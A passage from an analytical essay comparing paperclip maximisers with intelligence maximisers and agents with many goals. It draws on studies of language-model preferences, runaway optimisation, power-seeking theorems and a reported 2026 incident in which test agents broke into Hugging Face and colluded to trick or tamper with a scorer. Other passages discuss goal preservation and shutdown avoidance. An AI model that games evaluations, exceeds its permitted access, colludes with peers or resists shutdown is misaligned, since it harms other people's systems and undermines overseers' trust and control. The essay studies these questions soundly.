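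The models also treated time differently from a paperclip maximiser. Mazeika and colleagues offered them a choice between 1,000 dollars immediately and another sum up to five years later. GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic curve, a common way for people to discount the future. Yudkowsky's formula for the paperclip maximiser has no discount, so a paperclip that lasts for a second a billion years from now counts as much as one that lasts for a second today.

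A model with many goals can still have bad ones. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and asked the model to compare these futures with others. Larger models were less willing to accept reversals of their strong preferences. This resembles goal preservation, but the models only answered questions about imagined futures, and the researchers say their results don't show that present models actively resist changes to their values. Larger models also tended to dislike outcomes that would give them coercive power, which a paperclip maximiser would welcome if it could use the power to make paperclips.

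As models became more capable, their utilities became more similar to one another. If greater intelligence caused this, it would be evidence that intelligence and goals are correlated in practice. But large models also learn from overlapping collections of text, and Mazeika and colleagues favour this explanation. To separate these explanations, someone would have to train equally capable models on very different material.

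### Values learned together with knowledge

Heylighen (2026) makes a more ambitious argument for a link between values and intelligence in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. He starts with living things, which have to keep rebuilding themselves to survive. Natural selection eliminated those that pursued the wrong things and left the survivors with internal substitutes for selection. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might have poisoned it. Evolution gradually added more of these checks, from taste to fear and curiosity, and people later added learned ones such as social norms. Heylighen argues that an organism never combines them into a single utility function.

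Language models did not evolve in this way, and Heylighen thinks they have no drive of their own to survive or dominate. Their goals come from users' prompts. But they learn from text that contains human values as well as human knowledge, and these values help them focus on what is relevant. Without values, he argues, any intelligence would face the frame problem, because so many things could affect a realistic decision that no physical computer could consider every combination. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models. He also thinks that no machine could compute a realistic utility function, which would rule out instrumental convergence.

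If his account of where values come from is right, training on human text is less likely to produce a paperclip maximiser. A system that learned to imitate people would pick up many of their concerns, and further training would have to remove or override nearly all of them before the system pursued only paperclips.

The frame problem would be a more serious objection, because it concerns whether such an agent is possible, but the argument from it is weaker. It shows that an agent needs some way to ignore most of what it could think about, but not that it needs a rich set of human values to do so. A chess program can't examine every possible game, but it finds good moves by examining only promising lines of play. The workshop machine could compare a few plans for the month using rough forecasts. A paperclip maximiser could also learn from people what is worth noticing without adopting their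 goals, just as a confidence trickster can study what his victims care about.

Heylighen's claim about drives also doesn't rule out instrumental convergence, which requires a goal but not an evolved appetite for power. A prompt could supply that goal. Heylighen says that people select AI systems for their usefulness, but in training, developers select for scores that are supposed to measure usefulness. He himself compares exploiting such scores to schools teaching to the test.

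### One quantity out of control

Short questions reveal little about how a model behaves when it has to act repeatedly. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, in simple 100-step text simulations, with ten trials per model. At each step, the model saw the full history of its actions and their rewards, with a separate reward for each objective.

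In one simulation, both models largely succeeded in keeping a single quantity close to a target while random changes pushed it up and down. When they had to regulate two independent quantities, they often began well and then increased one of them without limit. By the end of one trial, GPT-4o mini was adding up to 325 units per step, and the quantity was almost 11,000 above its target of 100. The scoring rule awarded 325 points for adding 325 units but deducted more than 100,000 for the overshoot.

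Another simulation let the model divide up to ten units per step between two stocks, A and B. Each stock had diminishing returns, and the scoring rule penalised imbalance. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into A from step 11 and finished with 1,076 units in A and 154 in B. Its last ten units earned about 0.9 points in A, but would have earned about 6.3 in B. The penalty for imbalance on that step alone was 460 points. Explicitly telling the models to balance the stocks improved their performance, but the failures still occurred.

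Pihlakas and Kuriakose conclude that these failures systematically resemble runaway optimisers. The outputs do resemble them, but it is doubtful that a goal produced those outputs. A model that cared about its total reward would have stopped, because it was losing far more points than it gained. A model with a lasting desire for one quantity would probably have favoured it from the start, but these models often behaved sensibly for tens of steps before failing.

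Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that these runaways may happen because language models tend to continue patterns, including patterns in their own earlier answers. After a model has answered 20, 25 and 30, for example, the next number in the pattern is 35. They also suggest that training may favour maximisation by default, or may combine rewards in a way that makes it acceptable to neglect one of them. They did not test these explanations against each other. The models succeeded throughout some trials, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose reported selected trials instead of overall failure rates, so the results show that runaways happen but not how common they are.

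### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A paperclip maximiser would depart from its builders' wishes in the same direction every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent models' errors are by splitting them into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around their average. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. The table gives an example with machines that are supposed to make 100 paperclips a day.

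| Output on alternate days | Average | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 80 | 80 | 400 | 0 | 0% |
| 80 and 120 | 100 | 0 | 400 | 100% |
| 70 and 110 | 90 | 100 | 400 | 80% |

A machine that ignored its instructions and made a million paperclips every day would have an enormous error and an incoherence of zero.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Harder questions require more reasoning, which could explain part of this pattern, but it also appeared among attempts at the same question, where longer attempts were more incoherent although about equally accurate.

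Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

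Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as variance falls. If bias² falls from 100 to 10 and variance falls from 100 to 40, the total error drops from 200 to 50, but incoherence rises from 50% to 80%. Inconsistent answers to difficult questions also don't show that an agent has inconsistent goals. Clippy could give a different wrong answer to the same metallurgy question each time and still want only paperclips.

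Hägele and colleagues point out a more important limit, which is that they believe the training goals for their tasks were reasonably well specified. Where training rewards the wrong thing, they worry that consistent error would become the main kind of error as models become more capable, because capable models would pursue the wrong target accurately, as the machine in the paperclip story does.

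The researchers also argue on theoretical grounds that we should expect incoherence, because systems that optimise a fixed goal are vanishingly rare among all possible dynamical systems. But training doesn't pick systems at random. Systems that multiply correctly are also very rare, and engineers build them all the time. A better reason to expect incoherence is that small errors accumulate over a long series of actions unless something corrects them. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. Averaging is harder to apply to actions in the world, because an agent often can't undo an action and try again.

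These results are compatible with the growing consistency that Mazeika and colleagues found. Mazeika and colleagues combined many one-letter answers to short questions, while Hägele and colleagues measured how much separate attempts at longer tasks differed. When Hägele and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 an open-ended question about being disconnected, it gave a different response almost every time. A model could have fairly stable preferences on average and still be unreliable at acting on them.

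### What the agents wanted at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity exercises broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the safety group Redwood Research relied heavily on other AI agents to analyse about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

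Accidental flaws in the exercises made many of the agents' tasks impossible to solve as intended. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They recognised that it was unethical and outside their assignment, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. At least one agent refused to take part. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in a summary with the same title that the most common reason for joining was to learn how to trick the scorer or tamper with it. The agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

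This fits Christiano's claim that training produces models that pursue high scores. According to Wiblin's summary, Christiano thinks the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles and didn't aim to take complete control. His warning therefore doesn't depend on a goal as strange as making paperclips.

An essay in the Breakthrough Journal, by writers who say they have no special expertise in AI, describes the agents differently. It finds little evidence that they acted of their own volition. It argues that training rewarded undetected cheating, and that the agents then applied this learning to impossible tasks, with enormous computing budgets and weak safeguards. The essay also calls the paperclip maximiser farcical. A commenter on Planned Obsolescence, a blog by another of the investigators, suggests that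 the system may simply have been trying very hard to complete its task, and found that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator helped.

These readings are closer than they look, since Christiano and the Breakthrough Journal essay both trace cheating to training. An agent also doesn't need consciousness or free will to have a goal in Armstrong's sense. It only has to reach similar outcomes from very different starting points. The agents never found the general method they were looking for, but they kept trying different ways to get past the scorer, which suggests a goal of this kind, though it is less clear what the goal was.

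Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which is surprising if each agent's only goal was a high score for itself. But METR found that recruiters often approached agents that had little budget left, and urged some to take part on the grounds that they had probably been disqualified already, so those agents had little to lose. Others may have learned in training to cooperate, or may have been pursuing the whole group's success. The investigation didn't cover how training produced the behaviour, so it can't show which explanation is right. Most of the activity also came from a single unreleased model that OpenAI calls highly persistent, and other models may have different motives.

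One part of the incident closely resembles the machine that tries to make a million paperclips. Within four hours, the agents had found a general way to cheat that would probably have worked. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained their answers, so they spent days trying to get around that check. Although a passing score is a limited target, their uncertainty about reaching it led them to take far more extreme actions than it required.

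### The closest present resemblance

None of the systems in these studies is a paperclip maximiser. The language models in *BioBlue* came closest in their output, since they increased one quantity without limit, but they probably weren't pursuing it as a goal. The agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved most like one, because they planned, cooperated, and put getting past a scorer ahead of rules and other people's property.

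Even so, wanting a high score is different from wanting paperclips. An agent that wants a high score cares about a measurement, like the machine that altered its counter, and could be satisfied without changing anything else in the world. The score also belonged to a particular task, and the investigators did not report that the agents wanted to keep collecting scores after the task ended, whereas Clippy's goal covers the whole lifetime of the universe. The agents also showed some concern for their peers, which Clippy would have only as a means to making paperclips.

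A present language model is therefore better described as having many preferences, some weak or inconsistent, and as sometimes pursuing one goal above all others during a task. This suggests that current training is more likely to produce a maximiser of scores than a maximiser of paperclips. Turning a temporary pursuit of scores into a lasting final goal would still take further training or some other change, and none of these experiments tested whether that would happen.

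## An agent whose final goal is intelligence

A paperclip maximiser wants intelligence only because intelligence leads to more paperclips. Some writers think that any machine that became intelligent enough would want intelligence for its own sake, whatever it wanted at first. If they are right, a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser either could not exist or would turn into an intelligence maximiser.

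### Nick Land's reversal

In 2008, the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal would give an advanced AI the same few drives. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis builds on this idea. The British philosopher Nick Land accepts the list of drives but denies that they are merely means to other goals.

Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys* reproduces the central passages of Land's 2013 blog post "Against Orthogonality". Land lists four drives, self-preservation, efficiency, resource acquisition and creativity, and claims that they "exhaust the domain of real purposes". Elsewhere he puts intelligence above the rest. He therefore defends the diagonality thesis, that final goals converge as intelligence increases. Taylor credits him with inspiring much of her thinking about orthogonality, although she rejects the diagonality thesis.

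Land argues from history in the post: "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." A terminal value is a final goal, and hypertrophy is overgrowth. For example, a taste for sugar helped our ancestors survive, and some of their descendants now devote their lives to pastry. Pollack finds the historical claim plausible. He writes that if nature is all there is, love, honour and justice are adaptations that helped spread genes, although people experience them as worthwhile in themselves.

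But even if the claim is true, it doesn't favour intelligence. Love, honour and pastry are different goals, so the history of means that became ends is mostly a history of agents with many goals. A paperclip maximiser could arise the same way, if a machine that made paperclips to earn money for its owner came to want them for their own sake. And what nature has produced is a poor guide to what engineers can build, since they already build things that nature never has, such as bicycles.

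Pollack objects that Land cannot know whether there are purposes outside nature. He adds that if there are none, he is free to choose any goal, such as loving his neighbour or studying what makes societies healthy and happy. This is a good reply, because if there are no higher purposes, becoming more intelligent isn't one either.

In *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, the philosopher Lê gives an economic version of the argument. Competition forces producers to invest most of their profits in better means of production, which bring in more profits to invest, so improving the means becomes the real end. Lê finds the same pattern in Friedrich Nietzsche's idea of the will to power, and thinks Bostrom and Omohundro came close to it but didn't fully reverse means and ends. He concludes that this reversal applies to every agent that pursues goals.

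Land agrees with much of this but complains that societies keep diverting the proceeds of capitalism to other projects. His complaint counts against Lê's conclusion, because people who spend the proceeds this way evidently want something other than more capitalism. All agents need means to reach their ends, but it doesn't follow that the means are what they want.

### Whether thinking can serve another goal

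In "Stupid Monsters", another post from the same blog, Land argues that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser can't exist. He claims that nothing thinks unless something drives it to think. An advanced intelligence also has to work on itself, and Land believes that it would change a goal imposed from outside. His main evidence is that natural selection built human brains but failed to make them serve the spread of genes.

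The first step is reasonable, because an agent whose other goals always stopped it from thinking would not become very intelligent. But a paperclip maximiser has a drive to think, because thinking leads to more paperclips. To rule it out, Land would also have to show that the drive to think pushes out every other final goal, and he doesn't. A mathematician can want to understand prime numbers and also want her children to be happy.

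People use contraception, so natural selection clearly failed to give them the single goal of spreading their genes. But most of them didn't become intelligence maximisers instead. They want food, sex, friends, status and music, and many stop studying as soon as they have a job. This shows that a process that shapes minds can give them goals other than the one it optimises for. It is evidence about whether training would produce a paperclip maximiser, but it doesn't show that a machine that already wanted paperclips would lose this goal by thinking.

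A more moderate version of Land's argument is close to Christiano and Taylor's worry about internal processes that take over. The part of a mind that scores possible futures by how many paperclips they contain might stay simple while the other parts grow far more intelligent and find ways around it, as people get around the cravings evolution gave them. But the parts that took over could have almost any goal, and nothing in this scenario makes intelligence the most likely one.

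### The intelligence pill

Land thinks the original story of Gandhi and the murder pill is an obstacle to thought. In "Will-to-Think", he imagines a different pill that would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might also change what he wants, perhaps radically. Gandhi can't predict the change, because only someone who has taken the pill could think it through.

Land calls the desire to take this pill the will-to-think, and he allows only two answers: Gandhi takes it or refuses it. The choice depends on whether there is "anything we trust above intelligence" as a guide to doing the right thing. Land says that there is not. Anyone who answers otherwise contradicts themselves, in his view, and history shows that they can't keep it up. (Part of his reason is that those who refuse to think will lose to those who don't refuse.)

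In *Book review* (jessicata, 2024), Taylor recommends Land's blog as the best place to start reading him, and she is inclined to take the pill. She thinks human values apply to the real universe only after people have elaborated and changed them by thinking, so protecting them from thought makes little sense. But she regards this as an argument about humans. It is much less convincing for a machine designed to keep its predictions separate from its goal, since such a machine could think for a long time without its goal changing.

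A reader of Taylor's review replied that Gandhi has more than two options. He could look for other ways to become more intelligent and choose the one least likely to upset his values. He could first study metaethics to better understand what it means to preserve a value. Or he could work out which methods of thinking tend to reach correct philosophical conclusions, and only then reflect on what he wants. Taylor agreed that Land was overconfident but thought the objection missed the point of the story. She argued that although no such pill exists, thinking makes people more intelligent, and thinking at length about metaethics will in practice change their values. The reader doubted this last claim, because some people study metaethics, conclude there are no moral facts, and decide to keep the values they already have.

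The reader's point is stronger for a paperclip maximiser than for Gandhi, because the machine can quantify its options. In this example, it makes no paperclips if it loses its goal.

| Option | Chance of keeping its goal | Paperclips if it does | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay as it is | 100% | 1 million | 1 million |
| Take the pill | 10% | 50 million | 5 million |
| Study slowly and carefully | 90% | 20 million | 18 million |

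The machine studies when that third option is available. If its only choices were to take the pill or stay as it is, it would take the pill, despite a 90% chance of losing its goal. So an agent can take Land's pill without caring about intelligence for its own sake.

An intelligence maximiser would not necessarily take the pill either. The pill might leave it brilliant but interested only in gardening, and it would then stop improving itself. If it wants to be as intelligent as possible for as long as possible, it has the same reason to protect its goal as a paperclip maximiser does. Someone who takes the pill without knowing what they will want afterwards is relying on intelligence to determine their goals, which is different from having intelligence as a goal. Land's question treats intelligence as a guide to doing the right thing, so the goal is still to do the right thing.

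### What it would maximise

For paperclips, a builder has to decide whether microscopic or simulated ones count. For intelligence, there isn't even an agreed thing to count.

Land describes intelligence as whatever reduces disorder locally and guides things into improbable states, correcting itself by its results. A planet covered in identical paperclips is an extremely improbable state, so a paperclip maximiser would fit the first part of this description fairly well. Land could object that the paperclips don't maintain or correct anything, but the machines that make and guard them do.

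Legg and Hutter's measure, the weighted average of rewards that AIXI maximises, is more exact. It gives an agent with policy π the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ), summed over every computable environment μ

where V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in the environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces μ.

Suppose there were only two environments, one with a 3-bit program and a weight of 1/8, and one with a 5-bit program and a weight of 1/32. An agent that earned 0.8 in the first and nothing in the second would score 0.1. An agent that earned 0.4 in the first and 1 in the second would score only about 0.08, although it had mastered the more complex environment.

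Almost all the environments in the sum are imaginary, so an agent that maximised this score might make itself worse at dealing with the real world in order to do better in imaginary ones. It could never calculate its score exactly, because no program can find K for every environment. The score also has an upper limit, so an agent already close to it could gain very little.

The measure also counts the reward an agent actually earns, not what it could earn if it tried. A brilliant paperclip maximiser that ignored every reward it couldn't turn into paperclips would score poorly. To score well, an agent has to pursue whatever reward each environment offers, including a reward for making paperclips. An intelligence maximiser of this kind would try to become a mind with no preferences of its own among those rewards, unlike the independent will that Land describes.

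A different goal is to be able to reach as many future states as possible. Researchers have studied a version of this goal, called "empowerment". If an agent has exact control over what happens, its empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different situations it could bring about within a given time. Eight possible situations give 3 bits, and sixteen give 4. An agent with this goal has no reason to use an option unless doing so opens others.

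An agent could also maximise the total amount of computation performed. This is easier to measure than intelligence, and physics limits how much of it anyone can do with a given supply of energy. But a machine can do a lot of computation without being intelligent or learning anything, for example by adding one and one a trillion times a second.

The agent could instead aim for the highest intelligence that any mind ever reaches, even for a moment. Once a record was set, it would value only the chance of breaking it, and otherwise wouldn't care if every mind ceased to exist immediately afterwards.

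These goals lead to different actions. Suppose an agent has enough energy for only one project. It can redesign its learning methods, build spacecraft and fuel stores, run its existing chips on simple sums, or build one extraordinarily intelligent mind that stops working within an hour. The figures are invented, and the scores are on Legg and Hutter's scale.

| Project | Lasting score | Situations it could then bring about | Operations performed | Highest score reached |
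|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redesign its learning | **0.6** | 1,000 | 10³⁰ | 0.6 |
| Build spacecraft and fuel stores | 0.4 | **1,000,000** | 10²⁹ | 0.4 |
| Run simple sums | 0.4 | 100 | **10³²** | 0.4 |
| Build a mind that burns out | 0 | 1 | 10³¹ | **0.9** |

An agent with any one of these goals would choose the project with the highest figure in that goal's column, so four agents that might all be called intelligence maximisers would choose four different projects. Two of those projects look nothing like what people usually imagine, because one leaves a warehouse of chips doing sums and the other leaves no mind.

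The builder also has to decide whose intelligence counts. An agent that cares only about its own might take apart every other mind for materials. An agent that adds up the intelligence of all minds would prefer a thousand minds that score 0.5 to a single mind that scores 0.9. An agent that maximises the average could raise it by killing everyone who scores below it.

### Whether the goal is as arbitrary as paperclips

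Land's defenders accept that a designer could give a machine many different goals, but deny that intelligence is just another of them. They argue that every agent needs some intelligence to achieve anything, whereas few need paperclips. A machine that reflected on its goals would therefore have a reason to keep wanting intelligence that it wouldn't have for any other goal.

One of these defenders, who writes as Lumpenspace, debated the podcast host Liron Shapira in *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*, which Shapira published with a transcript. Lumpenspace claims that "the more you increase intelligence, the more your goals become having more intelligence". As evidence, he compares an ant, a mouse, a cat and a person, in that order, and says that people are far more interested than the others in increasing their own intelligence and abilities.

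This is true of people and cats, but instrumental convergence predicts it too. People, unlike cats, can see that learning to read will help them with nearly everything else. The comparison would favour Lumpenspace's claim over instrumental convergence only if the more intelligent animals wanted intelligence even where it did nothing else for them. The animals he compares are also related and were shaped by the same evolutionary process, so they are weak evidence about machines.

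Lumpenspace adds that a superintelligence wouldn't fill the universe with paperclips because that would be boring. This objection supports an agent with many goals rather than an intelligence maximiser, because boredom is a reason to want variety. An intelligence maximiser has no more use for variety than a paperclip maximiser does, unless variety makes something more intelligent. It would spend a million years on the same dull exercise if this raised its score.

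Lumpenspace also mentions the australopithecines. He thinks a modern city would have terrified them, and he is very glad they didn't manage to impose their values on us. Shapira replies that a large minority of past humans, perhaps a fifth, would approve of modern life on the whole if someone described it to them fully, even if they disliked parts of it. He thinks people can accept some change in values without endorsing whatever comes next. The example also has the same problem as the murder pill. We are glad the australopithecines failed because we have our values and not theirs, but approving of a change afterwards is no reason to choose it beforehand.

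Critics of Land answer more simply that being useful for every goal doesn't make something a final goal. Everyone in a town may need the same bridge to get to work, but nobody goes to work in order to cross the bridge. Of the four projects in the table, an agent with some other goal would have reason to redesign its learning or store fuel, as long as the benefits outweighed the resources used, but no reason to run pointless sums or build a mind that burned out before it could help. The argument that every goal needs intelligence is therefore a reason to pursue intelligence only where it is useful for something else.

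Defenders sometimes reply that intelligence, unlike a paperclip, can create new kinds of value. But this makes intelligence a means again, because the final goal becomes whatever new value it creates. Many people will agree that a universe of growing minds sounds better than a universe of paperclips, but if those minds created nothing except even more intelligent minds, the defender would still have to explain why that was worth having.

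A more careful defence appeals to universality. Someone might notice that they care more about people than about dogs largely because people think better, and that they would care as much about dogs that thought as well as people do. They might conclude that they value intelligence in general rather than human intelligence in particular. This could be a good argument for that person, but it gives a paperclip maximiser no reason to change its goal, because the maximiser doesn't start by caring about people, dogs or general principles. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows intelligence as a final goal, just as it allows any other, so an agent that wanted intelligence wouldn't be evidence against the thesis.

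Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), a deliberately polemical talk by another philosopher, discusses positions whose own claims make them immune to reasons. Land's position risks this when he infers what is right from what will survive. If the survival of intelligence proves that it was the right goal, a universe full of paperclips would prove that paperclips were the right goal.

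Intelligence may still be a less arbitrary goal in one respect. An agent needs some idea of its own abilities to plan well, so a goal stated in terms of those abilities could reuse that idea. By Taylor's argument about description length, a random process would then produce intelligence maximisers more often than paperclip maximisers. A builder who wanted paperclips could still add the extra bits needed to specify that goal.

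## The two agents while they are still growing

A paperclip maximiser or an intelligence maximiser with only one workshop can't do much towards its goal. Before it can fill a planet with factories or computers, it needs energy, materials, knowledge and years without interruption. An agent with several goals, such as knowledge, company and variety, needs the same things. All three therefore have reason to grow before they do anything else on a large scale, and growing could take up nearly all of their effort for a long time.

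Comparing the agents at this stage assumes that they already have their goals. The results concern how differently the three would behave if they all existed, and are not evidence about whether a paperclip maximiser is possible or likely.

### Omohundro's drives

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) defines a drive as a tendency that a sufficiently advanced AI will have unless something explicitly counteracts it. Suppose each of the three agents runs an identical workshop with a power line, a few computers and some money.

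Omohundro begins with self-knowledge and self-improvement. An agent can't redesign itself well without an accurate model of how it works, so all three agents would study their own software and replace the slow parts. The paperclip maximiser would stop when the next improvement would leave it with fewer paperclips overall. The intelligence maximiser has no such stopping point if its goal is improvement itself. The many-goal agent might turn down an upgrade that made it think faster but also made it find its friends boring.

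He also expects self-improving systems to clarify their goals and write them down as utility functions. According to his *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), any irrationality in a system is an opportunity for improvement, so the agents would become more consistent as they grew. The paperclip maximiser has little to clarify, apart from doubtful cases such as whether microscopic clips count. The intelligence maximiser has to decide what counts as intelligence, and the many-goal agent has to decide how much company it would give up for a given gain in knowledge.

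All three would protect their utility functions from change, for the same reason that the paperclip maximiser refused to switch to thumbtacks. They would also protect whatever measures their success, whether that is a count of paperclips, a set of intelligence tests, or several measures at once. Omohundro allows for exceptional systems that want to modify their utility functions. The many-goal agent could be one if, for example, it wanted to become kinder.

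The details of an agent's goal matter more for self-protection. The paperclip maximiser would let someone dismantle it if a better paperclip maximiser took its place. An intelligence maximiser that cares about the world's intelligence would let a more intelligent successor replace it, but one that cares only about its own intelligence would not. The many-goal agent might value its life as an end in itself and still risk it for a friend.

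The last drives in the 2008 paper are to acquire resources and to use them efficiently. Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, argued that self-improving systems would allocate all their resources by one universal principle. The usual rule in economics is to move each resource to wherever one more unit does the most good, until no move would help. But agents with different goals can follow this rule and still budget differently. Suppose a spare computer would bring in 400 paperclips if used to study steel and 250 if used to study learning algorithms. The paperclip maximiser would use it to study steel, while the intelligence maximiser would use it to study learning algorithms. If studying learning algorithms would bring in 500 paperclips instead, which is quite possible early on, both agents would choose that.

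The 2007 paper also lists creativity. The paperclip maximiser would invent alloys, engines and computer chips, but it would paint pictures only if they sold for enough to buy steel. The many-goal agent might paint because it enjoys variety.

Some goals would not produce these drives. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives as examples an AI that wants to use as few resources as possible and one that wants to be as unintelligent as possible. An intelligence maximiser that cares only about the highest intelligence ever reached is a partial exception, because it has no reason to survive once it can no longer break its record.

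### A universe divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned part of this reasoning into theorems. They imagine a universe divided into n regions, where each region i has a state sᵢ. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. The resources it sends to a region determine what it can do there, and its actions can use up resources or produce more. At the end, its utility is

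U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

and it follows whichever plan leads to the highest U. It is indifferent to a region if Uᵢ is the same whatever happens there.

A plan for a region is a "cheap lunch" if it brings in new resources and permanently uses up none, though it may need some to start. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels take energy to make but later generate more energy than that.

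Suppose a paperclip maximiser has a workshop beside a forest it doesn't care about. Without outside resources, it can make at most 1,000 paperclips. Solar panels in the forest would replace the resources used to build them and supply enough energy for 5,000. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that in such a case, every optimal plan takes resources from the forest. This can be true even if the agent cares about the forest. If the difference between the best and worst states of the forest is worth 3,000 paperclips to the agent, every optimal plan still takes resources from it, because 5,000 is more than 1,000 + 3,000. If the difference were worth 6,000, the theorem would no longer guarantee this.

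The proof doesn't depend on what the agent makes in the workshop, so it also covers an intelligence maximiser that would use the energy to run computers. It covers many-goal agents too, but they are likely to care about more regions, and about some of them a great deal. An intelligence maximiser that adds up the intelligence of all minds would place some value on a town full of people. It would still exploit the town if the energy could run enough extra intelligence elsewhere.

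Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a powerful agent could take resources from both Earth and space. They are replying to writers who expect such machines to leave the Earth alone because space has far more resources. A square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on it holds roughly another 100 million. Anyone who expects an indifferent agent to leave this energy alone has to argue that collecting it would not be worth the resources required.

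In their worked example, the Bit Universe, agents can share a need and still act differently. Each region consists of bits, which are either 1 or 0. The agent wants ones, though it may value them more in some regions than in others. It can burn a bit, permanently destroying it, to get one unit of energy, or spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1.

Suppose there are three regions of one bit each: a store of paperclips, a computer running several minds, and a broken workshop. The store and the computer are in good order, so their bits are 1, and the workshop's bit is 0. The numbers are invented and show how much each agent values having a region in good order.

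| Agent | Store | Computer | Workshop | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximiser | 3 | 0 | 5 | Burn the computer, repair the workshop |
| Intelligence maximiser | 0 | 3 | 5 | Burn the store, repair the workshop |
| Many-goal agent | 3 | 3 | 2 | Leave everything alone |

Both maximisers want one unit of energy for the same repair, but each destroys something the other would keep. The many-goal agent does nothing, because it would gain 2 from the repair and lose 3 by burning either the store or the computer. This depends on its particular values and not just on having several goals. If it valued the workshop at 4, it would burn one of them.

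In this very simple model, the agent knows all the consequences of its actions and is not part of the world it acts on. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say these assumptions make it awkward to analyse self-preservation and intelligence enhancement. They could represent death as a permanent loss of useful actions, for example, but they regard such workarounds as ad hoc. Their theorems therefore support the drive for resources more than the drive for intelligence, the one that matters most when comparing Clippy with an intelligence maximiser.

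### One final state against three

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked which actions are best for most of the goals an agent could have. Suppose a robot stands at a junction. If it turns left, it enters room A and can never leave. If it turns right, it can choose to stay forever in room B, C or D. Each room gives a fixed reward at every step, and the robot wants the highest average reward in the long run. If the four rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, each room is equally likely to be the best, so turning right is best in three cases out of four.

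Turner and colleagues don't need to assume a particular distribution. Any four different rewards, such as 9, 6, 4 and 1, can be assigned to the rooms in 24 ways. Room A gets the highest reward in six of these arrangements, so turning right is best in the other 18. When the long-run possibilities on one side include a copy of those on the other, their theorem guarantees that the larger set is best in at least as many arrangements as the smaller one, whatever the rewards. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) strengthened this to at least three-quarters of the arrangements in a small example from the earlier paper.

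Turner and colleagues define an agent's power as its average ability to achieve a range of goals. In state s, it is

POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where R(s) is the reward for being in s, V* is the total reward that the best policy would earn from s onwards, and E is the average over possible reward functions. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much each later step counts compared with the one before. If the rewards for the rooms are random numbers between 0 and 1 and γ is close to 1, the robot's power is 1/2 in room A. At the entrance to the other three rooms it is about 3/4, the average value of the highest of three such numbers.

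Models of this kind often represent shutdown as a state the agent cannot leave. In many of them, avoiding shutdown is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even if survival is not itself a goal. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts can kill the player. Most ways of assigning rewards to the game's situations make it best to avoid dying immediately, although few resemble its real scoring. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that the exceptions may be as rare as one in a million.

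These results assume that the world has a finite number of states, that the agent can see which state it is in, and that it follows an optimal policy. The result about rooms also assumes that the agent cares only about its long-run average reward. It predicts where the agent will end up but not the route it will take, and in some worlds gaining power is a detour for most reward functions. Turner and Tadepalli point out that the real world is not fully observable and that trained agents may be far from optimal. They extend the approach to many other kinds of decision-maker, including ones that learn from their environment.

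Counting arrangements also gives them all equal weight, whereas designers choose rewards for a purpose. And what is best for most goals may not be best for a particular one. If the only paperclips were in room A, a paperclip maximiser would turn left. Predicting its behaviour requires looking at how its world produces paperclips.

### What the critics conclude

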